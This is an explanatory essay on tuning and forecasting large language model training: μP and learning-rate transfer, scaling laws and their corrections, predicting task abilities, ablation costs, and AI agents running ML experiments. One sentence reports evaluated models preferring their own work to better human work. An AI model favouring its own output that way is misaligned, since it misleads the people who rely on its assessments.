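In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They fitted a formula for the learning rate to models with between 550 million and 3 billion weights, and separately tuned a μP proxy with 2 billion. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, using the learning rate from each method. The fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a final stage of training on better data, the 4-billion-weight model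 scored 43.5% on a broad English knowledge test with the fitted rate and 42.2% with μP, and 42.8% and 40.6% on a similar Chinese test.

They also looked for the problem that μP is supposed to fix, in which a network's internal numbers grow uncontrollably as it gets wider. This did not happen in their network with ordinary starting weights and one learning rate. But the attention scores did grow uncontrollably when they ignored QK-norm, a component that rescales the numbers behind those scores. So newer architectures may already prevent part of the problem that engineers once needed μP to solve.

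This is a serious challenge to μP, but it does not show that the calculation about width is wrong. Zhou and colleagues also transferred settings to longer training, and the problem may lie in the rule they used for that, which came from Mlodozeniec and colleagues. That rule is based on experiments in which the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, and its developers warned that it might not suit other schedules. Zhou and colleagues instead held the rate constant for most of training.

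The two teams also disagree about whether separate learning rates for different parts of the network help. Zhou and colleagues saw no significant gain from them. Mlodozeniec and colleagues varied everything at once, whereas Zhou and colleagues divided the network into only four groups and used a greedy search, which can miss improvements that require several groups to change together.

Fitted formulas can disagree with each other. The one from Zhou and colleagues lowers the learning rate as the amount of training data D grows, in proportion to D^(−0.35), while Step Law raises it. The formulas differ here because Zhou and colleagues held the batch size fixed and Step Law lets it grow, the same effect that Ajroldi and colleagues found. The disagreement about model size is harder to explain. For a model with ten times as many weights, Step Law cuts the learning rate to about a fifth, and the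 other formula cuts it to 60%. The two formulas were fitted with different architectures and schedules, which suggests that a fitted formula applies only to the training recipe it came from, although *Predictable Scale* calls Step Law "universal".

A formula can also become inaccurate outside the range in which engineers fitted it. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models of 22 to 707 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens. At the larger scales, the best learning rate was higher than a straight-line extrapolation on logarithmic axes predicted. They also extrapolated from smaller models trained with about a fifth of the largest run's compute. The predicted rate was so low that the largest model would have needed 8% more training to compensate.

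Most of the bend disappeared when Yang and colleagues changed what they measured. Many layers rescale their outputs, so only the direction of their weights affects the result. The researchers therefore tracked how far that direction turns at each step, which they call the effective learning rate. With the same budget, predictions based on this quantity required only 2.2% extra training. Predicting from short runs of the full-size model cut this to 1.3%.

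In practice, developers mix theory with trial and error. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fitted law for learning rate and weight decay. The developers fixed two of its exponents in advance, using a rule about how the two settings should change together, which left fewer numbers to fit.

### Does μP work for the reason its theory gives?

The derivation assumes that c, the resemblance between new inputs and the inputs that produced an update, does not depend on width. Kosson and colleagues measured this kind of alignment in Llama-style models and found that the assumption holds only briefly at the start of training.

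Their explanation is that real batches are very large. Each step averages the pushes from every token in the batch, and the push from a given token is perfectly aligned with that token's own inputs. Pushes from unrelated tokens are aligned only by chance, which makes each one weaker by a factor of √n, where n is the width. But random pushes from B tokens add up to √B times the strength of one. With a million tokens per batch and a width of 2,048, the unrelated pushes are together more than 20 times as strong as the token's own. The theory works early in training, when pushes from different tokens mostly point the same way, but not later, when they no longer do.

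After that, Kosson and colleagues argue, each step should change the weights by the same fraction at every width. μP's lower learning rate for wide networks would make this fraction too small, but raising the weight decay corrects this. Adam's steps make the weights larger and weight decay makes them smaller, until the two effects balance. The fraction is then proportional to √(ηλ), where λ is the weight decay. Dividing η by 16 and multiplying λ by 16 keeps the product the same, so the wide network changes as fast as the narrow one. The weight decay multiplier in the table above makes this adjustment. When Kosson and colleagues kept λ fixed, the best learning rate no longer carried over well in longer runs.

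On this account, μP's lower learning rate helps mainly by making the start of training gentler. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping μP's scaling and adding an extra warm-up in which the learning rate grows exponentially. Settings then transferred well from small models to large ones, though the warm-up could need tuning and high learning rates were less stable. Stretching the ordinary linear warm-up to half the run did not work.

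In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) attribute most of μP's benefit to another part of the method, its higher learning rate for the embedding layer. They listed four differences between μP and a standard network and trained all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding learning rate was enough to make the standard network transfer about as well as μP. This does not undermine the 1/n rule for hidden layers, because their standard network already divided every learning rate by its width. The important change was exempting the embedding layer from that division.

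Kalra and Barkeshli add that the theory assumes a network far wider than the number of training steps, but real runs have many more steps than units in a layer. A formal proof that the best learning rate carries over to wider networks appeared only in 2026. It covers networks without nonlinear operations, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

The rules are still as useful to someone whose training setup resembles the ones in which they work, but there is now less reason to trust them elsewhere. The original explanation gave engineers no reason to multiply the weight decay by the width. Several teams discovered by experiment that this was necessary, and Kosson and colleagues could then explain why.

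Settings that stay stable across model sizes do not always give the best results. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), which studies models that predict what users will do next, reports that μP more than halved how much the best learning rate shifted with model size, but that standard initialization gave a lower loss at every size tested.

### What engineers still have to search for

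Where the rules work, they remove the coupling between a model's scale and its learning rate, starting weights and optimiser settings. An engineer still has to find the proxy's best learning rate (0.004 in the example) by trying values, and the proxy's settings remain coupled to each other.

Settings meant to stop a model from memorising its training data are a further exception. Greg Yang's team did not expect them to transfer, because the right values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The team warned that its method may not be enough when engineers adapt a model on a small dataset.

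A new architecture usually needs a new derivation. In *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale*, Liu and Gu (2026) had to work out rules for a type of network that handles long text more efficiently, because the best learning rate shifted with width under the standard convention. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) calls reliable transfer an open problem for mixture-of-experts models with more than about 128 small experts. A new optimiser can also make transfer unreliable. In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), one earlier style of depth rule failed to keep the best learning rate stable with Muon, a newer alternative to Adam.

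The rules also don't determine which architecture to choose. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) applied Complete(d)P in particle physics, which removed the need to retune the learning rate for each model size. But each size still had a best ratio of width to depth, which the researchers had to find by experiment. Loosemore's worry about choosing the wrong mechanisms therefore still applies.

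The data mixture has no counterpart to the 1/n rule. Engineers usually try mixtures on small models and assume that the best one there will also be best for a large model. Gan and colleagues describe a method called RegMix that depends on this assumption, which its developers call rank invariance. A formula called BiMix gives a reason for caution. For text of one kind, it makes the loss proportional to

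(1/r^a) × (B/s^b + C)

where r is that kind's share of the training data, s is the number of training steps, and a, b, B and C are constants that engineers fit for each kind of text. If b is larger for code than for web pages, the part of the loss on code that training can remove falls faster as training goes on. An extra percentage point of code may then be worth a lot in a short run and much less in a long one. The best mixture for the proxy would be wrong for the large model, and engineers would have to fit the formula at several training lengths to find out.

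## Whether predicted loss tells engineers what a system will be able to do

Engineers also use small models to forecast how well a large one will do. They record the final loss of many small runs, fit a formula called a scaling law, and use it to calculate the large model's loss before training it. They can use such a law without knowing why it holds.

The best-known one is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

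where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can always guess the next token. The second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of having too little text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs. They got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives

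L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Doubling the number of weights would lower the predicted loss by about 0.02, and doubling the amount of training text would lower it by about 0.03. The formula doesn't explain why its exponents are 0.34 and 0.28.

### Two corrections

Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must therefore train on less text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that most of any extra computation should go into making the model larger. Under their rule, ten times the computation meant a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team later concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2.

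Developers had meanwhile trained very large models on little text for their size. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per weight. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per weight. It had used about as much computation to train an earlier model, Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most benchmarks.

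Hoffmann's team attributed the discrepancy to the learning rate, because Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all its models without adjusting it to the length of each run. Tomer Porian and colleagues re-examined the causes in 2024. According to the summary in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), they traced the discrepancy to which weights researchers counted, how long the learning rate took to climb, and whether researchers retuned the settings at each scale. These choices affect small models most. If poor settings hurt small models more than large ones, extra size looks more valuable than it is, and researchers can't detect the mistake from the fitted curve.

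*Small-Scale Experiments* also measured how much tuning a scaling law requires. The researchers fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on larger ones. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no law. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were easier to tune. Between 4 million and 134 million weights, the share of random settings that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% to 28.1%, and the effective dimension fell to about one. Poor tuning therefore most affects the small runs that engineers extrapolate from.

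The 2022 fit also had a mistake. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered the data from one of the DeepMind paper's graphs, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. Hoffmann's team found that its own fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit.

The corrected constants change Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.94 to 1.97, but they have a much larger effect on the recommended model size and amount of text. With Chinchilla's computation, the best model under the original constants has about 32 billion weights and is trained on 3 trillion tokens, while under the corrected constants it has 73 billion weights and is trained on 1.3 trillion. DeepMind built a model close to the second because two other methods had given similar results. By the original formula, the loss of the 32-billion-weight model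 is only 0.007 below Chinchilla's. The loss is nearly flat around the best division of computation between model size and text, so a tiny error in the predicted loss can more than double the recommended amount of text.

### Forecasts of a single large run

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the most famous forecast of this kind. Engineers fitted a scaling law to training runs that each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used it to predict the model's final loss on company code excluded from the training data, and the forecast was very close.

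OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Its researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate in each group. The report shows a very accurate forecast for one group and describes most of the others as almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Outsiders could not check these results because OpenAI did not publish the model's size, data or settings.

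An open project has since done something similar. Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes one model from Delphi, a series trained with a single recipe at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations. The recipe adjusts the learning rate for each run by rules like those of Complete(d)P, which guards against Kaplan's problem. The team published a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance. The forecast was within 0.2% of the result and took 1/300 as much computation as the run.

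The choice of formula matters too. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasting methods on seven Delphi runs larger than any used for fitting. The Delphi team's own forecasts missed the loss by 0.018 on average, and a plain fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149. A general-purpose prediction program did best, with an average error of 0.009. It started from Hoffmann's formula and learned from the small runs how to correct it.

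Engineers can also forecast the loss throughout a run. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the loss curves of different-sized models have the same shape after a simple rescaling, if engineers scale the settings together. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined this shape with a law for the final loss. It used models with 1.2 to 4.2 billion weights to predict the loss curve of a 7-billion-weight model to within 0.5% throughout the run. An engineer could use such a curve to notice that an expensive run was going wrong long before it ended. But every model had the same ratio of text to weights, and the predicted run used only about three times as much computation as the largest run used to make the forecast.

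Forecasts get worse the further they extend beyond the small runs they are based on, because those runs contain little information about E. At very large scales the other two terms almost vanish, so the prediction is mostly E. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted several laws to separate samples of small runs. The laws agreed near the data, but their values of E differed widely.

This can reverse a decision about architecture. The same researchers compared putting the layers that rescale a network's internal numbers before each main block with putting them after it. Putting them before was better at every size tested. If each design had its own E, the laws predicted that putting them after would eventually do better, but if both shared one E, the laws predicted that it would not. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) addresses this problem by searching all the fits that are nearly as good as the best one for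 the most extreme predictions, which gives an engineer a range instead of a single number.

### Where the exponents might come from

A theory that derived the exponents from the data could reduce the need for these small runs. In one simple account, text contains a huge number of patterns, a few important and most rare. Suppose that failing to learn the k-th most important pattern adds k^(−1−a) to the loss. A model with room for the first N patterns misses the rest, which together add roughly N^(−a)/a. The loss then follows a power law whose exponent comes from the data. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, describes a more exact version, in which the strengths of the data's main directions of variation follow a power law and, as a result, the loss does too.

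This explains the form of the law, but someone still has to find the value of a. Simon and colleagues list several other possible explanations, including the number of dimensions in which the data really varies and how networks pack many features into few units. They add that the exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, got closest to a prediction for real text. They considered models that are large enough and train for long enough that only the amount of text limits them. Their argument has three steps:

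- Tokens that are further apart are less strongly related. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the relation falls as n^(−b).
- In a sample of D tokens, chance produces apparent relations of strength about 1/√D. A model can learn only from relations stronger than this, so it can use context up to a distance of about D^(1/2b).
- With n tokens of context, the best possible loss is above its final value by an amount that falls as n^(−g).

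Putting the usable distance into the last step gives an excess loss that falls as D^(−g/2b). The formula assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, and Cagnetta and colleagues found evidence that their models did.

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the researchers measured g = 0.325 and b = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141, with an uncertainty of 0.025. Ten times as much text should remove about 35% of the excess loss on the stories and 28% on the articles. The losses of models they trained fell at rates compatible with both exponents, and they had not adjusted any constants to get this match.

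Cagnetta and colleagues could find b by counting pairs of tokens, but there are far too many long contexts to find g by counting. They instead estimated g from the losses of trained models, including one trained on the largest amount of text in the study, so they did not forecast an exponent that nobody had yet measured. The usable context was also only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can use more than 100,000. Simon and colleagues cite the work as progress, but engineers still have to measure the exponents.

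### Do abilities appear suddenly?

People use models to answer questions and write programs, and it is not obvious how these abilities depend on the loss. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well, and called such abilities emergent. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights could do almost no arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, but scores rose sharply at that size. If abilities arrive like this, engineers can't predict them by testing a series of small models. Goertzel had predicted a similar jump for AGI programs that reached a critical level of completeness.

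Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jump often comes from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token the score is 11%, and at 95% it is 60%. The model improves steadily at predicting tokens, while its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer's team found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring methods, both of which gave no credit for a near miss.

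Delphi's models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations score near chance on several benchmarks, but the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly as training compute grows. The Delphi team therefore forecasts those probabilities first, then converts them into scores using a curve fitted to other developers' models.

The jump still matters despite Schaeffer's argument, because someone who needs a working program cannot use one that is 95% correct. To forecast when a model will write a working program, an engineer has to predict the probability of each token accurately and know how errors combine, since errors in real answers are not independent. Some jumps also remain under less strict scoring, according to work cited in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025).

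### How often scores follow the loss

Lourie, Hu and Cho examined how often scores on individual tasks improve predictably as a model's loss falls. They used 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), which had found a law relating a model's loss to its average score over many tasks but left predicting individual tasks to future work. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

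The 39% figure comes from one set of fairly small models, and some of the irregular tasks might look regular over a wider range. In one comparison, scores on a set of yes-or-no questions showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another study with more varied models. Irregular results are still a problem for an engineer who has only small models to extrapolate from. The result also shows that a smooth average can hide many tasks that behave differently.

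Even the choice of text used to measure the loss can change the conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared how models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, improved on a set of conversational questions as the loss fell. Which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured the loss on ordinary web pages or on computer code.

Loss is a much better guide when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if their sizes, settings or architectures differ. An engineer can then choose between two architectures by comparing their losses, without predicting any ability. The rule may have exceptions, since *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models with nearly identical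 loss differed substantially on tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends checking the rule on a few easy benchmarks each time, which takes few resources. But the rule doesn't help engineers choose the data, which is a large part of building a model.

### Forecasts from models that cannot do the task

Some researchers predict task scores without assuming a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of publicly available models to make such predictions. It uses the loss on individual tokens because averaging the loss hides useful information. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. The network can extend a trend, but it explains even less than a scaling law does.

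van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to learn from models that score near zero. They give each model some help, for example the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with many of the words hidden. More help raises the score smoothly, even for models that fail without it. They then fit one formula to all the scores:

score = max(F, G + (A − G) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

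Here C is the logarithm of the model's computation (or of its size), H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The researchers fit the constants F, G, A and the three βs. The formula adds the effects of help and computation inside the same sum, so more help can make up for less computation. Small models given a lot of help therefore show the part of the curve that large models reach without help. To forecast a large model's ordinary score, the researchers use its value of C and set H to zero.

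They tested this on Delphi with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another model that had seen the solution helped by influencing each token of the answer. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, which scored at most about 2% without help, the formula predicted the 25.9% score of the model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the smaller models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points with help and 21 without.

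This is a large improvement, and it weakens the claim that near-zero scores give no warning. But the forecasts are much less exact than forecasts of loss, and van Adrichem and colleagues made them for models that already existed. The forecasts also depended on repeated runs. When only the original run was used for most of Delphi's budgets, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also needs correct, readable solutions to every problem, which will be harder to get as models take on problems that people cannot solve.

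### After reinforcement learning

Post-training complicates these forecasts because it can greatly change a model's scores even when pre-training stays the same. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates roughly the best scores that developers can reach from a given amount of pre-training computation, instead of a typical score.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study the two stages together. They trained models on records of human games, then on examples of reasoning about moves, and finally by reinforcement learning that rewarded solved puzzles. They summarised the results in a formula:

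R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

R is the share of puzzles solved, L the pre-training loss, N the number of weights, T the amount of pre-training data, C the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and C₀ a fixed reference amount. Models with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. At the largest amount of reinforcement learning, ranking the models by loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by puzzles solved (rank correlation 0.99). Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a language model with a billion weights on mathematics and compared versions saved at 14 points in its pre-training.

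Pre-training loss can remain informative after reinforcement learning, at least when the rest of the recipe is fixed and a program can check the answers. Shen and colleagues describe the rate of improvement as a local trend, and the trend broke down on easy puzzles once strong models could solve nearly all of them. The overall score also did not show that, on hard puzzles, reinforcement learning taught the models some correct moves they had almost never chosen before but made them more likely to repeat some of their mistakes.

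### What an average can miss

Even a very accurate forecast of loss can miss a new ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on a particular skill, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1 when it acquires the skill. Its average loss falls by only 0.00004. If a forecast of 1.94 were as accurate as Delphi's, with an error of 0.2%, it would be off by about 0.004, which is about 100 times as large as that drop.

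Engineers can predict a model's average loss over many texts well, for one recipe, within the range they have tested or a moderate distance beyond it. This is enough to plan a training budget or compare two architectures. To find out whether a model will be able to do a particular task, such as breaking into a computer network, they need a separate forecast based on a test of that ability. van Adrichem and colleagues hope that hints will help safety teams make such forecasts, but they have not yet tried the method on safety tests.

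## What the trial and error costs, and how much of it machines can do

Developers use scaling laws to predict the loss for a given recipe, but they have to find the recipe first. They do this with ablations, short training runs that each test one choice. Hugging Face described the process in detail for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights trained on 11 trillion tokens. The team ran more than 100 ablations, but several problems still appeared only in the full run.

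### One change at a time

Hugging Face started from Meta's Llama architecture and the recipe for its own previous model, SmolLM2. Each ablation changed only one thing. Most architecture tests used the small model with a billion weights. To test the data mixture, the team trained the full-size model on 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the final amount. The team felt safe ruling out a change that hurt a short run, but wanted a longer run before trusting one that helped.

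The SmolLM3 team had reason not to simply follow published advice on how much computer code to include in the training text. Earlier research had recommended 25%, because code seemed to improve a model's reasoning in ordinary language too. But with 25% code, SmolLM3 did much worse on English tests, and with 10% it did no better than with none. These ablations measured how code affected English performance, but people had to decide whether the ability to program was worth that effect. The team chose 10% because it wanted a model that could write programs.

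Within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply because the storage system was moving parts of the 24-terabyte dataset elsewhere to make room. After the team fixed this, training kept slowing down because the program that supplied the data built an index that grew with the planned number of steps. In short runs, the index had never been large enough to matter. The team replaced the program, but the new one read long files from start to finish, so one bad file of code could fill a whole batch and make the loss jump.

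The team noticed the most serious fault after a trillion tokens of training. The loss curve looked fine, but SmolLM3 was scoring below SmolLM2 at the same point in training, although SmolLM2 had only 1.7 billion weights. The team had split the new model across pairs of processors and given both processors in a pair the same random seed, so their starting weights were correlated. The full-size ablations had split the model in the same way, so both models in each comparison probably had the fault, which would explain why the results had seemed sensible. The team found the cause within a day because it had already tested almost everything else. It then restarted training from the beginning.

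None of these faults was in a setting anyone had planned to tune, so better ablations of the learning rate or data mixture would not have prevented them.

### What the experiments cost

SmolLM3's final run took 276,480 processor-hours. Ablations took another 115,200, and the restart and debugging took 46,080. The final run therefore accounted for 63% of the total.

At OpenAI the share was far smaller. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final training runs of models it released. That 10% excludes the experimental runs that prepare for a final run. The other 90% also paid for basic research and for generating artificial training data, so not all of it went on tuning. But if even a ninth of it went on experiments that a good theory would have made unnecessary,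 the theory would have saved about $500 million, as much as all the final runs cost.

Hugging Face could spend a smaller share on experiments partly because other developers had already paid for many of them. It started from a published architecture and settings that earlier teams had refined over years. Epoch AI similarly points out that a competitor who learns what works can reproduce a leading model for a fraction of the original cost.

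### Programs that choose settings

Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, but engineers rarely have a gradient for settings such as the learning rate. They usually have to train a model with a setting to find out its effect. Automatic methods for choosing settings are therefore designed to get as much information as possible from each run.

Bayesian optimisation does this in a loop:

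1. Train the model with a few different sets of settings and record the losses.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For any untried settings, it gives a predicted loss μ and an uncertainty σ, which is usually larger the further the settings are from those already tried.
3. Calculate how much each candidate can be expected to improve on the best loss so far.
4. Train with the most promising candidate, add the result to the data, and return to step 2.

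If b is the best loss so far and z = (b − μ)/σ, the expected improvement is

EI = (b − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ is the area under it to the left of z. Suppose the best loss is 3.00. One candidate has a predicted loss of 2.99 with an uncertainty of 0.01, and another has a predicted loss of 3.02 with an uncertainty of 0.10. The expected improvements are 0.011 and 0.031, so the method tries the second, even though it will probably be worse. It has a 42% chance of being better, and it could be much better.

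DeepMind used this method on AlphaGo, its Go program, before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The tuned version won 66.5% of games against the version it replaced. But the method often failed among the cliffs in the search over 79 settings.

Population-based training, which Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, changes the settings during training. It trains perhaps 20 or more copies of a network at once with different settings, and periodically compares their scores. Copies in the bottom fifth take the weights and settings of copies in the top fifth, multiply each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continue training. This produces a schedule of values for each setting in the time of a single run, but uses as much computing as many runs.

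This method favors short-term gains, so copies that lower the learning rate too early tend to win the comparison. Choosing a schedule one stage at a time leads to the same mistake. The method also can't easily compare networks of different shapes, because one can't copy another's weights.

Automatic methods do not always beat people. In earlier projects, Hugging Face tried two such methods for choosing the data mixture. Both tended to weight each source roughly in proportion to its size, and neither did better than careful manual ablations.

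### AI agents as experimenters

All these methods search a list of settings that people have written, but an AI agent can read the results, think of a different kind of experiment and write the code for it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well agents choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a second model, the same one every time, wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor.

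Jaffe and Sherburn used eight open-ended tasks, which they keep secret so that nobody can train models on them. In a sample task that they did not use, the researcher has to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages, deciding how to filter out spam, how much of each language to include and what order to put the text in. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and took the best attempt on each task as the standard.

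Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, typically needing less than half as much experimental computing to reach the same score. The estimate is rough because there were so few tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months.

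The quality of the final results grew much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023, with no sign of speeding up. Newer models reached an expert's result sooner, but they were not going beyond it at the same pace.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models could predict an experiment's outcome from its description and the run's earlier results. The models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive guess that the score would not change and the minimum set by random variation. A researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment, so this ability can partly substitute for a coarse theory, though it gives engineers no formula to check.

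The agents were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually made one change at a time, as Hugging Face recommends.

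Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the agents' submissions by originality. Many only tuned a known recipe. The more efficient attempts mostly combined known components, and some changed a component's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did the experts' submissions, so this may be due as much to the tasks and the 40-hour limit as to the models.

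Other tests are less favourable to the agents. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

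One likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal's agents received a score after each experiment, while the quality of a research article is harder to reduce to a number. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but argues that much of AI research is not like that. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

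Choosing which problem to work on is even harder to score, and TasteVal leaves it out. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. A mismatch is weaker evidence against a proposal than a failed experiment would be, because a proposal nobody pursued may still have been good.

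### When the search changes the design

Loosemore objected to self-tuning because it can adjust truth values but can't reveal that the system shouldn't store them. Automatic searches have since made this kind of change to a system's design.

In 2023, Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google and UCLA searched for a better optimiser by treating it as a short program. They started with AdamW, a common version of Adam, and let the search add, delete or alter lines at random. Each new version trained a small model, and the search kept the versions that worked best and edited them further. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square. The search led to an optimiser named Lion, which stores only one average, m. Apart from weight decay, Lion changes each weight by

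−η × sign(βm + (1 − β)g)

where η is the learning rate and β sets how much the average counts. Only the sign matters, so every weight moves by the same amount. The researchers tidied up the program by hand, but the search had found that it could do without a number that the original design stored for every weight. That is very close to what Loosemore said a tuner could not do.

In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google applied a similar method to the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The two main changes their search made were to square the output of a nonlinear step and to mix information from neighbouring tokens inside the attention mechanism. In one comparison, a model with about 500 million weights then needed a quarter as much training computation to reach the same quality.

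Both searches started from designs that people had refined for years and ended only a few edits away from them, so they provide little evidence of whether a search could find a very different design. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues instead started from empty programs and basic mathematical operations. Their search found a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, but people had invented that decades earlier, and the tasks were small.

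The searches also needed a score that could be measured quickly on a small model. Chen's team found that the optimisers that did best on tiny tasks often did poorly on larger ones, so the team retested the leading candidates at larger scales before choosing. If a design shows its value only in a complete, full-size system, as Goertzel and Wigmore expected of an AGI, this kind of search would discard it early.

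### Who tunes the tuner now

Goertzel thought each tuner could be a little simpler than the system it tunes, until the last one was simple enough for people to set by hand. Population-based training fits this pattern well, because its rule for copying and changing settings takes a few lines. AI agents do not fit it, since Opus 5.5, for example, is far more complex than the small models it can train on a single processor.

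The regress still ends, because developers finish tuning the agent before it starts tuning anything. They may have had help from an earlier model, which they tuned with less help. The chain of tuners therefore goes back to models that people tuned themselves, and earlier tuners need not be simpler than later ones. This supports Goertzel's belief that machines could take over tuning that is too complex for people, but not his view that a chain of ever simpler tuners was almost the only way to do it. It also isn't quite the self-tuning he had in mind, because the agent improves another system without changing its own weights.

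People still choose what counts as success. In 2019, DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Each agent learned from rewards for events such as picking up the flag. Population-based training adjusted the size of those rewards, so researchers no longer had to set them by hand. But the researchers had chosen winning matches as the goal that the rewards should serve.

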